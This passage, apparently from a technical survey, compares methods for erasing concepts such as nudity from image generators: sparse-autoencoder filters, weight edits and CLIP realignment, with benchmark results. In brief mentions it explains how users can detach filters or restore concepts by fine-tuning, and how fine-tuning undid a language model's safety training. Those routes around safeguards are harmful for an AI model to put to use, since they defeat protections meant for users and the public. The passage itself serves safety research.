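The strength of the edit also depends on the feature's mean on concept samples. The paper calls the multiplier "normalized" by this mean, but the formula multiplies by the mean instead of dividing by it. If the "nudity" feature had a mean of 0.1, the same γ of −1 would move the coefficient from 1 to only −0.1. One feature per style and a multiplier of −1 worked for all 50 styles. Objects needed individual tuning, with 1 feature for cats, 30 for trees and multipliers between −5 and −30.

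### What SAeUron removes and what it misses

The table compares SAeUron with SalUn on UnlearnCanvas. SalUn, the strongest competitor, retrains the weights most relevant to the concept. The first column is unlearning accuracy, and the next two are in-domain and cross-domain retention.

| Method and task | Concept removed | Same kind retained | Other kind retained | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, styles | 95.80% | 99.10% | 99.40% | 98.10% |
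| SalUn, styles | 86.26% | 90.39% | 95.08% | 90.58% |
| SAeUron, objects | 78.82% | 95.47% | 95.58% | 89.96% |
| SalUn, objects | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |

An unmodified model would average about 67%, since it would retain nearly everything and remove nothing. SAeUron averages 94.03% over both tasks and SalUn 92.43%, well ahead of the other eight methods compared. SAeUron's lead comes entirely from the style task, which is the less relevant one for a safety filter.

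The object averages also hide some severe failures. After SAeUron had removed "human", the classifier still found a human in 91% of the images that should have lost one. It still found statues in 73% and trees in 67%. Removing cats also reduced the recognition of dogs to 0% and of rabbits to 3%, while bears and horses were unaffected. Cywiński and Deja traced the confusion of cats and dogs to a single feature, active where the head will be, that their score selects for both animals in the first ten denoising steps. They reasonably count the ability to find such a cause as a strength of SAEs, but finding the shared feature did not give them a way to remove cats and keep dogs.

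For nudity, they trained another SAE on activations from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs plus the prompts "naked man" and "naked woman". On I2P, NudeNet's detections fell from 743 to 18, compared with 28 for the next best method. Detections of buttocks, female breasts and genitals alone fell from 320 to 8. Harmless images got only slightly worse. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, rose from 14.04 to 14.37. Their CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 31.34 to 30.89.

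SAeUron does almost nothing to reduce less visual harms. Across all of I2P, the Q16 classifier flagged 46.9% of the unmodified model's images as inappropriate, and 44.6% with SAeUron. The share rose slightly for hate, from 44.2% to 45.4%, and for violence, from 46.3% to 46.9%. A medium-strength version of Safe Latent Diffusion, which guides the denoising away from unwanted content, lowered the overall share to 28.2%. Cywiński and Deja explain that their SAE learns visible parts such as ears and whiskers, and that hatred and harassment have no such parts. An operator who needs to filter more than nudity would have to combine SAeUron with another method.

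The claim that one SAE serves many concepts holds up well for styles. With 49 of the 50 styles switched off at once, 99.3% of the images lost the removed style, and the classifier recognized the one remaining style in 96.7% of its images. Results were similar for three random choices of the style to keep. However, the concepts have to be in the training data, so an operator has to anticipate what the filter might need to remove. An SAE trained on only half of the styles removed the other half in just 51% of images, and retention of other styles fell to 67%.

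Because the SAE is so easy to detach, Cywiński and Deja recommend SAeUron only where users have no direct access to the model.

### Subtracting a phrase from the prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, apply the SAE to the text encoder instead of the denoiser. Generators differ a lot in their denoisers but share a few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several models. The operator also doesn't have to collect examples or score features, because a typed phrase is enough to specify the concept. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they trained an SAE with 3,072 features on activations from the tenth of the text encoder's 12 layers. The edit is

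x′ = x + λ · W · ENC(x_C)

where x is the activation for the user's prompt and x_C the activation for a phrase that names the concept. ENC computes the phrase's feature values, and the decoder matrix W turns them back into a vector. A negative λ removes the concept and a positive one adds it, so the same SAE can also make a scene more wintry or turn a car blue. For nudity on I2P they used λ = −0.5 and a list of words such as "naked", "exposed" and "topless".

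In this formula the SAE decomposes only the phrase, not the user's prompt, so the filter subtracts the same vector from every prompt, whether or not the prompt has anything to do with nudity. Suppose the phrase consists of two units of "nudity" in the two-atom example. With λ = −0.5, the filter subtracts one unit. This correctly moves the nude person to (2, 0), but it also moves a clothed person from (2, 0) to 2·d1 − 1·d2 = (1.4, −0.8). SAeUron's condition would have left the clothed person unchanged, because the "nudity" feature would have been inactive.

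On I2P, the share of images with nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%, or from roughly 840 images to 17. Negative prompting, a common option that gives the generator text to steer away from and doesn't need an SAE, resulted in a share of 0.74%, or about 35 images. The gap between the two methods was larger on prompts designed to defeat filters.

The 0.36% figure is also likely to be optimistic, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the SAE on the I2P prompts. They then compared layers, SAE sizes and values of λ by how much nudity remained on I2P, and the main test used the settings that did best. With λ = −0.1, for example, 2.59% of the images still contained nudity. The filter also worked on adversarial prompts that were not in the training data, so its effect is not limited to the prompts it was trained on. But its I2P result is weak evidence of how well it would work on new prompts from ordinary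 users. The 0.36% also can't be compared directly with SAeUron's 18 detections, because it is a share of images, SAeUron's figure is a count of body parts, and the two used different confidence cut-offs.

Image quality declined somewhat on harmless captions, with FID rising from 16.71 to 18.67 and the CLIP score falling from 31.3 to 30.8. Kim and Ghadiyaram also showed 22 volunteers pairs of images for harmless content, one from the original model and one with nudity steered away. The volunteers preferred the steered image in 44.7% of cases and the original in 44.9%, but they were asked only about visual quality, not whether the image still matched the prompt. Kim and Ghadiyaram note that stronger steering can change the identity of objects, such as the style of a bench in a winter scene.

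### Sparing what harmless concepts share

A phrase like "naked woman" activates features for the human body as well as for nudity, and subtracting all of them also damages images of ordinary people. In *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025) try to edit only the features that no harmless concept activates. Their method, Interpret-then-Deactivate, also works in the text encoder, after the eighth layer, with a much larger SAE of 524,288 features.

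They first run the name of the target concept through the SAE, take each feature's highest value over the tokens of the name, and keep the features with the largest values. They do the same for a "retain set" of harmless concepts. Then they delete from the target's list every feature that appears on any of the harmless lists:

F_erase = F_target \ (F_1 ∪ F_2 ∪ … ∪ F_m)

where F_1 to F_m are the lists for the m concepts in the retain set. At run time the filter multiplies the features in F_erase by a fixed factor, usually negative. If "person" is in the retain set, the body features stay as they are. To remove several concepts, one merges their lists.

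This method depends heavily on the retain set. If no retained concept activates a shared feature, that feature stays on the list, and the edit will harm whatever else depends on it. If the retain set is very large, harmless captions may activate most of the features that "nudity" relies on, leaving few to edit. For their test on celebrities, Tian and colleagues used a retain set of 100 other celebrities and 1,000 captions of everyday photographs.

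As a second safeguard, the filter measures the distance between the edited embedding and the original. If the distance is large, the prompt probably contains the target, and the filter passes on the edited version. Otherwise it passes on the original unchanged. Without this check, the filter would slightly damage every prompt, because unlike SAeUron it doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back. The check also lets the SAE serve as a classifier without labeled examples.

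With 50 celebrities on the list, a face recognition program identified none of them in the generated images. It recognized 100 other celebrities in 89.12% of their images, the same share as for the unmodified model, because the distance check let these prompts through unchanged. This result is therefore evidence for the check more than for the selection of features. Prompts unlike anything in the SAE's training data are harder to handle, because the SAE may reconstruct them badly even if they are harmless. When the factor was strong enough, the filter classified as harmless over 95% of 10,000 real user prompts from outside the SAE's training data. The resulting images were closer to the original model's than those of the six other methods compared.

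For nudity, Tian and colleagues trained the SAE on everyday captions and 10,000 user prompts with high scores for explicit content, and selected features using the keywords "nudity", "naked", "erotic" and "sexual". NudeNet made 18 detections on I2P, the same total as for SAeUron but with a different composition. Ten were of male genitals, compared with seven for the unmodified model. The numbers are small and the detector makes mistakes, but the results suggest that the keywords found features for female nudity and missed others.

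### One feature for each concept

SAeUron needs up to 30 features for one object because training doesn't push an ordinary SAE to represent each concept with a single feature. The SAE is trained to minimize reconstruction error, and may well use one feature for a dog's ears, another for its paws and several more for dogs in particular poses. This is called feature splitting. It makes the filter harder to read, and someone has to search for the right number of features and multiplier for every concept.

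Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, counter it with labels. They start from a trained SAE and use SAeUron's score to assign each of the 20 objects and 50 styles to its best feature. Then they continue training with extra terms in the loss. The most important one is

−log σ(v)

where v is the input to the assigned feature before TopK, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term is averaged over the concepts present in each example. It is large when the "dog" feature is weak in a picture of a dog, and approaches zero as the feature gets stronger. A further term penalizes correlations between object features and style features, and an ℓ1 penalty keeps the other features quiet. The labels cost nothing, since they come from the prompts that produced the activations. The balance is delicate, though: when the researchers gave the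 labels about three times their usual weight, the generator produced blank white images.

The training concentrated the concepts. For flowers, the highest feature score rose from 0.0166 to 0.0404, with one clear peak. The average multiplier needed to remove an object shrank from −21 to −7. Tuning also takes much less testing. SAEmnesia requires testing only 7 multipliers per concept, whereas SAeUron might require testing each multiplier with up to 30 features, for a total of 210 combinations.

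SAEmnesia's lead over SAeUron in removing objects depends on which SAeUron results are used. SAEmnesia averaged 91.51% on UnlearnCanvas objects. Cassano and colleagues ran SAeUron with its published code and got 82.29%, which is 9.2 points lower. Cywiński and Deja had reported 89.96% for SAeUron on the same task, which is only 1.6 points lower. Most of the difference between the two SAeUron results comes from how often the classifier still recognized styles after an object was removed, which was 95.58% of the time in the original tests and 74.14% in the rerun. The reason is unclear. SalUn scored higher than both methods on objects, with 94.28%.

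On I2P, SAEmnesia reduced NudeNet's detections to 9, compared with 18 for SAeUron. It used two features, one for each of the two nudity prompts in the training data, which is an exception to the principle of one feature per concept.

Removing several objects together is harder than removing styles, for which the result was near-perfect even with 49 styles. Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects one after another, keeping the earlier edits in place. By the end, SAEmnesia had removed the objects in 92.4% of images and their rerun of SAeUron in 64%. The share of tests passed on content that should have been left alone fell to 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron. A safety filter that has to cover nudity, weapons, wounds and drugs is more like the case with objects.

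The new loss term contributes to the problem because it rewards a feature for responding to its concept but does not penalize it for responding to others. The correlation penalty applies between objects and styles, but not between two objects. Cats and dogs still shared their top feature in ten denoising steps, as many as with SAeUron. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge this interference and suggest stronger penalties for pairs of concepts that are similar according to CLIP. They also doubt that the design would scale from 70 concepts to 20,000 or more.

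Results on SDXL-Turbo, a model trained to draw an image in very few steps, are preliminary. An unsupervised SAE removed objects in only 14% of images, and SAEmnesia did so in 64%. But SAEmnesia retained only 45% of other objects, so the average of its two rates is 54%, just above the 50% for doing nothing. These numbers are unreliable because the classifiers were trained on images from a different model, and they don't yet show that the approach works on other generators.

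Labels also weaken the case for using an SAE, because a difference of means at the same block would give one direction per concept from the same labeled prompts, without any training. The benchmark tables for SAeUron and SAEmnesia do not include this method, so it is unclear how much of their success is due to the SAE.

### What the filters cost to run

All four methods add little to the time it takes to generate an image with Stable Diffusion.

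| Method | Where it acts | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret-then-Deactivate | Text encoder, once per prompt | 0.22% |
| SAEmnesia | Denoiser, at every step | 1.89% |
| SAeUron | Denoiser, at every step | 1.92%, or 2.56% as measured by Cassano and colleagues |
| Concept Steerers | Text encoder, once per prompt | 4.6% |

The differences reflect the researchers' hardware and code as much as the methods. SAEmnesia and SAeUron do nearly the same computation at run time, and in Cassano and colleagues' test they differed by 0.024 seconds per image, averaged over ten images. The result in the first row is plausible because that SAE, despite having half a million features, processes 77 tokens only once, which takes about 62 billion multiplications. SAeUron's smaller SAE processes 256 patches, with and without the prompt, at each of 50 steps, for a total of about 1.3 trillion multiplications.

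Concept Steerers has the smallest SAE but the largest overhead, 0.14 seconds per image on top of 3.02, probably because of how it was implemented. The filter subtracts the same vector every time, so an operator could compute the vector once and store it, leaving a single subtraction per prompt. Even with the measured overhead, the method is fast compared with others that don't change the model's weights. In the same test, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion took 8.59 seconds per image, and TraSCE, which computes gradients during denoising, took 15.62.

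A filter's percentage overhead on one generator does not carry over to another. Interpret-then-Deactivate takes about 5 milliseconds per prompt, which is negligible when the generator takes over two seconds for 50 steps. If a faster generator took only one step of the same length, those 5 milliseconds would be roughly a tenth of the total. A filter in the denoiser runs less often when there are fewer steps, so its percentage overhead depends mainly on how large the SAE is compared with the denoiser and on how many blocks it covers.

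Preparation may matter more to an operator who wants to remove a single concept. SAeUron's object SAE took 28 hours to train on one workstation GPU and its style SAE took 59 hours, and the training activations need a lot of storage. Tian and colleagues trained their SAE for nudity in 40 minutes on a faster GPU. When Cywiński and Deja tried SAeUron with training sets of only 100 to 1,000 images, it still removed styles well and took less total time than the methods that retrain the generator.

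## Writing the removal into the model's weights

Like Stable Diffusion's safety checker, an SAE filter protects a published model only while its users leave the filter attached. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, gave this as a reason to change the model itself, writing that their edit "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, compare their weight edit only with other weight edits, arguing that a user can trivially undo a detachable module.

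Training a new model without the unwanted images would also work in principle, but it takes a lot of compute and the removal is incomplete. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues still found 417 images with exposed body parts when they ran it on the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

The removable-module argument doesn't apply to a company that runs the generator on its own servers, since its users can't detach anything. For such a company, the advantage of a weight edit is that it adds no time or expense per image. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how much time three run-time filters add to SDXL-Turbo. SAeUron added 73%, compared with about 2% on Stable Diffusion, a much slower generator. The other two filters added 14% and 126%. The researchers estimated the extra cost at $110 to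 $960 per million images, assuming $4 per GPU-hour. That is at most a tenth of a cent per image, so for many services the delay will matter more than the money.

### ESD: training against the concept's own guidance

Diffusion models usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt c and once without it, and then moves beyond the first prediction in the direction of the difference:

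ε̃ = ε(x, t) + α[ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here x is the unfinished image, t the denoising step and α a number above 1. This is called classifier-free guidance. ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for the unwanted concept becomes

ε*(x, t) − η[ε*(x, c, t) − ε*(x, t)]

where ε* is the frozen original's prediction and η sets the strength. The formula comes from a simple aim. The new model should generate an image x with a probability proportional to P(x)/P(c|x)^η, so that an image becomes less likely the more clearly it shows the concept. By Bayes' rule, the gradient of log P(c|x) is the gradient of log P(x|c) minus that of log P(x). A diffusion model's noise predictions estimate these gradients up to a scale factor, which gives the difference in brackets.

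Suppose the original model predicts 1.0 for one entry of the noise without a prompt and 1.4 with the prompt "nudity". With η = 1, ESD trains the copy to predict 0.6 with that prompt. When a user later generates an image with the same prompt and α = 7.5, the original would use 1 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 4. The edited copy would use 1 − 7.5 × 0.4 = −2, provided that its prediction without a prompt is still 1.0, so guidance moves the image away from nudity.

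The training needs no collected images, only a phrase that names the concept. It takes 1,000 steps on unfinished images that the copy generates. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes a concept however the prompt is worded, so the researchers prefer it for nudity. When they used it to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed parts of that style from the work of other artists.

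### UCE: solving for new weights

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, avoid training altogether. Each cross-attention block uses one matrix to turn the prompt's token vectors into keys and another to turn them into values. UCE replaces each of these matrices, W_old, with the matrix W that minimizes

Σ_E ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + Σ_P ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

E is the list of concepts to remove and P the list of concepts to preserve. The target vᵢ is what the old matrix produces for a substitute, such as "art" for a painter's name or an empty prompt for "nudity". This is a least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution:

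W = (Σ_E vᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼcⱼᵀ)(Σ_E cᵢcᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼcⱼᵀ)⁻¹

Computing it takes less than a minute.

The two vectors from the earlier example, "person" = (1, 0) and "nudity" = (0.6, 0.8), show the effect of the lists. Suppose W_old leaves every vector unchanged, the target for "nudity" is zero, and "person" is on the preserve list. The new matrix can then meet both requirements exactly. But if "swimwear" is (0.8, 0.6) and is on neither list, the new matrix turns it into (0.35, 0), removing most of it. Adding "swimwear" to the preserve list creates a third requirement, and the matrix can meet only two exactly. The best compromise turns "swimwear" into (0.53, 0.24) and leaves a third of the "nudity" vector in place.

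Real token vectors have hundreds of dimensions, which leaves much more room, but the lists of concepts to remove can also be long. Gandikota and colleagues removed the styles of 100 artists with little damage to other images, whose CLIP score fell from 31.32 to 30.08. When they removed 500 artists, the score fell to 21.06 and FID rose from 14.49 to 72.40. A recent successor, *Empty SPACE* (2026), applies a similar formula repeatedly to get a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero.

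### MACE: many concepts at once

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, noticed that removing a word's own vector is not enough. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so the other words of a prompt also carry traces of the concept. When the researchers replaced the vector for "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. MACE therefore works in three stages:

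1. A formula like UCE's changes the keys and values of the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, the other words get the keys and values they would have if the prompt said "sky" instead.
2. For each concept, training produces a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the cross-attention weights. The training set consists of eight generated images per concept. A segmentation program marks where the concept appears, and the training reduces the attention weight that connects those regions with the concept's name.
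3. A second formula merges all the adapters into one set of weights.

The second stage mostly avoids the early denoising steps, when an unfinished portrait of Paul Walker could still become almost anyone. Changing the model's predictions at that point would also affect images of other people named Paul. With these precautions, MACE can remove up to 100 concepts. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) objects that training a separate adapter for every concept takes a lot of computation, and that the method can't be used on autoregressive generators, which produce an image piece by piece instead of denoising it.

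### Why critics call these edits opaque

Cywiński and Deja criticize fine-tuning for giving limited insight into how the model has changed, and they suspect that many such edits only mask the concept. Xiahou and colleagues object similarly to editing by formula, because it is designed to limit interference with other concepts rather than to find the features that encode the target.

The complaint applies most to ESD. Its loss depends only on the predicted noise, and training can reach the target through any combination of changes to the selected weights, which make up about a fifth of the denoiser when ESD is applied to SDXL-Turbo. UCE is easier to inspect because an engineer can read in its lists exactly what each edited phrase now maps to. But an engineer can't learn from those lists which visual features the denoiser uses to draw a naked body, or whether those features still work when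 another phrase activates them.

An edit can also be aimed without a dictionary. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, rely on earlier experiments that traced visual attributes to the first block of CLIP's text encoder. They first tried pushing that block's output for unwanted prompts in random directions. The share of nude images on a subset of I2P fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score for harmless images dropped from 0.310 to 0.187. Their final method still changes only the first block, but computes the loss on the output of the last block, where the encoder has assembled the prompt's full meaning. The edited encoder also works in Flux, a newer generator, without more training. The method shows where the edit takes place but doesn't provide a list of the visual features affected.

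### PEAK: training against selected features

*PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to select the features and then trains the generator to stop producing them. Its SAE reads the same block of Stable Diffusion that SAeUron uses for objects, but is much smaller, with 1,280 features.

To find the features for nudity, they had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "A photo of a naked woman, hyperrealistic 8k" and the same prompt without "naked". Each feature gets a score for each half of the pairs:

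score = (mean value over all steps) × (share of steps at which the feature is among the most active)

A feature with a mean activation of 0.5 that is among the most active at 40 of 50 steps scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A feature with a mean activation of 0.8 that is among the most active at only 10 steps scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. PEAK selects the features that score high on the nude prompts but not on the matching clothed prompts.

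PEAK's paired prompts improve on SAeUron's comparison with everyday captions because a feature for a single figure filling the frame would be active for both prompts in a pair, and PEAK would leave it unchanged. Not all the pairs are well made, though. One has a contradictory prompt for a nude woman in a white dress.

The edit then repeats the following steps 100 times, with eight prompts each time:

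1. The frozen original starts from noise and runs for one to eight denoising steps on a nude prompt.
2. The original and a trainable copy both process the resulting unfinished image.
3. The SAE encodes the activations of both models at the chosen block.
4. Training adjusts the copy's cross-attention weights to reduce the loss

L = mean(z_target²) + λ · mean((z_other − z*_other)²)

Here z_target contains the copy's values for the selected features, and z_other contains its values for the rest. z*_other contains the original's values for those other features, and λ is 0.02. The first term pushes the nudity features toward zero, and the second penalizes changes to the other features the SAE detects. After training, the SAE is no longer needed.

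The second term is essential. Without it, NudeNet detected no nudity on I2P, but the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 26.63 to 16.64. The choice of features matters just as much. Training against seven random features resulted in 619 detections, more than the unmodified model's 582. How the features are scored matters less. Scoring by strength alone resulted in 8 detections, by frequency alone in 9, and by both in 6.

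The table shows the main comparison. NudeNet made the detections on images generated from I2P prompts, and the last two columns show quality on 1,000 everyday captions. STEREO first searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model against them.

| Method | Nudity detections | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 582 | 26.63 | – |
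| UCE | 138 | 26.32 | 46.21 |
| MACE | 97 | 24.04 | 54.09 |
| ESD | 70 | 25.64 | 47.46 |
| STEREO | 6 | 25.16 | 54.24 |
| PEAK | 6 | 26.46 | 41.59 |

PEAK thus removes as much nudity as STEREO with less damage to other images. The count of 6 detections is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the value of λ that did best on these same prompts. Other values between 0.01 and 0.05 gave 9 or 10 detections, which is still far below the results of the three older methods.

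PEAK's lead over UCE is smaller on other concepts. Both methods removed the cartoon dog Snoopy almost completely, and a classifier still recognized about 95% of other characters and objects. With either method, the classifier still recognized Van Gogh's style in about 14% of images, but it recognized other styles in 82% of images with PEAK and 73% with UCE. PEAK also removed the video game character Mario, who was not in the SAE's training data. For violence, Jiang and colleagues show only example images, made by suppressing features at run time without changing the weights.

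To separate the dictionary's effect from that of the weight edit, the researchers set six of the selected features to zero while running the original model. Detections of armpits, bellies and breasts fell from 530 to 7, compared with 1 for the edited weights. The SAE therefore already removes nearly all of the nudity as a detachable filter, and the main benefit of training the removal into the weights is that the filter no longer has to stay attached.

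The SAE keeps only the 32 strongest features for each image patch, so the loss counts a nudity feature that drops to 33rd place as zero, even if some of its direction remains in the activation. Both terms of the loss also miss anything in the reconstruction error.

### ConceptACP: teaching one block the corrected output

Xiahou and colleagues' method, ConceptACP, also discards its SAE at the end, but uses it to produce the target outputs in advance. For the main experiments, they used SAEs that other researchers had published for SDXL-Turbo. There are four, each for a different cross-attention block, and ConceptACP selects among them automatically.

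It runs 50 prompts with the concept and a set without it, then scores every feature in all four blocks using SAeUron's formula, the difference in the feature's share of total activity between the two sets. It chooses the block with the highest-scoring feature for editing and selects every feature in that block that scores at least a fifth as high. For nudity, it selected two features in a block that mostly controls composition, and for Van Gogh's style, two features in a block that refines color and style. It selected eight for a church and nine for a parachute, probably because such objects have many distinct parts.

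Next, the SAE produces corrected outputs for the chosen block. For each prompt with the concept, it multiplies the strongest feature by a negative number a, and the other selected features by a times their score relative to the top one. With a = −8, a feature with half the top score is multiplied by −4. The SAE decodes the result into a new output for the block. Training then changes the block's weights to minimize

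L = mean(‖f(x) − y_corrected‖²) + λ · mean(‖f(x′) − y_original‖²)

where f is the block, x is an input from a prompt with the concept and x′ one from a harmless prompt. The first term teaches the block to produce the corrected output by itself, and the second to leave harmless inputs alone. The formula for the corrected output doesn't add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so the block also learns the SAE's inaccuracies, though only on prompts with the concept.

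Because the block's inputs and outputs are stored beforehand, training never has to run the rest of the generator. This reportedly cuts computation by 46.4%, with 100 passes over the data taking 670 seconds instead of 1,250. The saving is relative to the same method without stored activations, not to ESD or UCE. UCE edits Stable Diffusion in under a minute. Although ConceptACP changes only one block, that block contains 13.6% of the denoiser's parameters, slightly more than UCE changes.

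Xiahou and colleagues tested four concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. Their main measure is the share of images in which a classifier no longer detects the concept.

| Method | SDXL-Turbo, one step | SDXL-Turbo, four steps | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 17.2% | 28.2% | 73.3% |
| UCE | 41.5% | 31.7% | 66.2% |
| SAeUron | 43.7% | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| ConceptACP | 80.0% | 69.1% | 95.4% |

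ConceptACP's main result is a 36.34-point lead over SAeUron when the generator uses one denoising step. Even without any edit, the classifier misses the concept in 17.8% of the images. The lead reflects both ConceptACP's strength and the older methods' weakness on this model. ESD, for example, was designed for generators with dozens of denoising steps and has no effect with one. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, for which most of these methods were designed, SAeUron does slightly better than ConceptACP.

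However, SAeUron's images in that test were badly degraded, with an average FID of 267 compared with 82 for ConceptACP. Cywiński and Deja had found almost no loss of quality when they removed nudity from Stable Diffusion, so the rerun probably used much stronger settings than theirs. Xiahou and colleagues also tuned a and λ for each concept on the same benchmark. ConceptACP's advantage on SDXL-Turbo is large enough to remain after some correction for these problems, but its size is uncertain.

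Removal also worked less well than average for parachutes, which disappeared from only 46% of the images, and pieces of fabric often remained. When the target was nudity, the edited model sometimes left out the whole person. ESD, UCE and MACE can partly avoid this by specifying what should replace the concept, whereas ConceptACP only suppresses features.

Removals are easy to combine when the concepts are in different blocks. To remove both nudity and Van Gogh's style, the researchers put both edited blocks into one model, and each edit worked as well as it did alone. Churches and parachutes share a block, so the researchers had to train that block twice, and the success rate for churches dropped from 80% to 64%.

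### Measuring the change in features

A classifier evaluates only the images, so Xiahou and colleagues propose two measures of how the model changed internally. Both use an SAE to compare the edited block with the original.

The Feature Overlap (FO) score takes the 20 most active features before and after the edit. If r_c is the share that stays the same on prompts with the concept, and r_o the share that stays the same on other prompts, then

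FO = ((1 − r_c) + r_o) / 2

The Feature Activation Correlation (FAC) score has the same form, but uses cosine similarities between the average feature values before and after the edit in place of the two shares, so it also reflects features that stay in the top 20 but become weaker. An ideal edit scores 1 on both measures. ConceptACP averaged 0.90 on FO and 0.96 on FAC, compared with 0.76 and 0.73 for ESD.

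An FO score near 0.5 is ambiguous. A model that hasn't changed at all has r_c = r_o = 1, and one in which every leading feature has changed, even for harmless prompts, has r_c = r_o = 0, but both score 0.5. UCE scored 0.57, and ConceptPrune, which sets neurons associated with the concept to zero, scored 0.58. Xiahou and colleagues attribute UCE's score to too little change and ConceptPrune's to too much. Reporting r_c and r_o separately would distinguish the two cases.

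High scores can also be misleading. ESD scored 0.93 and 0.97 for parachutes, but its pictures turned into dense, abstract cartoons. ConceptACP also has an advantage because it trains the block to change the features that the scores measure. The researchers acknowledge that the measures may favor methods based on SAEs. For ConceptACP, the scores are best read as a check that the training had its intended effect in that block.

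### How much harder a weight edit is to undo

Gandikota and colleagues' claim that their edit can't be circumvented was too strong. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) found in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a removed concept can come back when someone fine-tunes the model, even on unrelated images. Whether it does depends on the method and the concept, and some ESD and UCE edits survived the fine-tuning. Extra training to protect the edit helped only in some cases. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports that concepts removed with MACE can also return after harmless fine-tuning.

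A weight edit is still harder to undo than a module. Deleting a module takes a small change to the code and restores the original model exactly. Reversing an edit by fine-tuning takes images, a GPU and some skill, and may restore the concept only partly. That difficulty will stop casual users, but probably not determined ones. Unlike a module, a weight edit can also be undone by accident, because people often fine-tune open models on their own pictures and could bring a concept back without noticing.

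It is unknown whether using a dictionary to target the edit makes it more durable. Jiang and colleagues call PEAK "persistent" because it withstands adversarial prompts, but they did not fine-tune the edited model. Xiahou and colleagues exclude later changes to the weights from the threats they consider. Both methods leave most of the network unchanged, so the generator may retain much of what it learned about the concept.

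Editing the weights does little to protect many existing models, because the original weights are public. Researchers test most of these edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, and a user who wants the removed concept back can download the original version. A weight edit protects a model only if the developer makes it before the first release and keeps the original private.

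## Realigning the shared text-and-image encoder

PEAK protects only the edited generator. The company that runs the generator may also run an image search and a chat model that describes pictures, and all three often use the same version of CLIP, such as the ViT-L/14 in Stable Diffusion 1.4. If a developer retrains this CLIP so that harmful inputs get the embeddings of harmless ones, each product becomes safer when it adopts the new encoder, without other changes.

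However, the new encoder only works in products that use the same version of CLIP. SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4, has a second text encoder that needs its own retraining, and the original LLaVA uses a higher-resolution variant of ViT-L/14. As with edited generators, anyone who runs an open model can also restore the original public encoder.

### Safe-CLIP

Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, developed the method that later work builds on. Let t* be an unsafe caption and t the same caption without the unsafe content. The aim is

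T(t*) ≈ T(t) ≈ T₀(t)

where T is the retrained text encoder and T₀ a frozen copy of the original. The first half means that the encoder ignores the unsafe content. The second means that harmless text keeps its old embedding, so a generator trained with the old encoder still understands it. The image encoder has to meet the same condition.

In the two-atom example, the embedding of a nude person is (2.6, 0.8) and that of a clothed person is (2, 0). Training teaches the encoder to embed both inputs in the direction of (2, 0). Nobody has to find a "nudity" direction first, because the encoder learns what to ignore from pairs of examples.

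No collection of such pairs existed, so the researchers generated one, called ViSU. They started from 165,000 captioned photographs in MSCOCO (COCO) and had the language model Llama 2 rewrite each caption into an unsafe one. Fine-tuning on 100 hand-checked examples was enough to undo the model's safety training. They then illustrated the new captions with an image generator tuned for explicit content. Each entry contains a safe image and an unsafe image, each with its caption.

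The loss for text contains the terms

−cos(T(t*), T₀(t)) − cos(T(t), T₀(t))

The first loss term pulls the unsafe caption toward its safe counterpart, and the second holds the safe caption in place. Further terms, which work like CLIP's original training, match both captions with the safe image. The image losses mirror the text losses.

To test image search, Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions as queries on a mixed pool of safe and unsafe images. Their realigned encoder ranked the safe counterpart first for 8.0% of the captions, compared with 2.0% for the original CLIP. When the pool included real photographs of nudity, the original CLIP returned one for 57.1% of sexual captions and the realigned encoder for 8.4%. A CLIP model trained from scratch on filtered web data returned one for 55.6%, so filtering the data had almost no effect.

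In Stable Diffusion, the new text encoder reduced the share of inappropriate images from 26.2% to 3.6% on ViSU's unsafe prompts, but only from 35.7% to 22.2% on I2P. One likely reason is that I2P prompts seldom describe harmful content explicitly. GPT-3.5 rated 79.1% of ViSU's unsafe captions as unsafe, but only 13.9% of the I2P prompts. In LLaVA, the new image encoder reduced the share of inappropriate descriptions of nude photographs from 62.6% to 26.7%.

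### HySAC: keeping unsafe content recognizable

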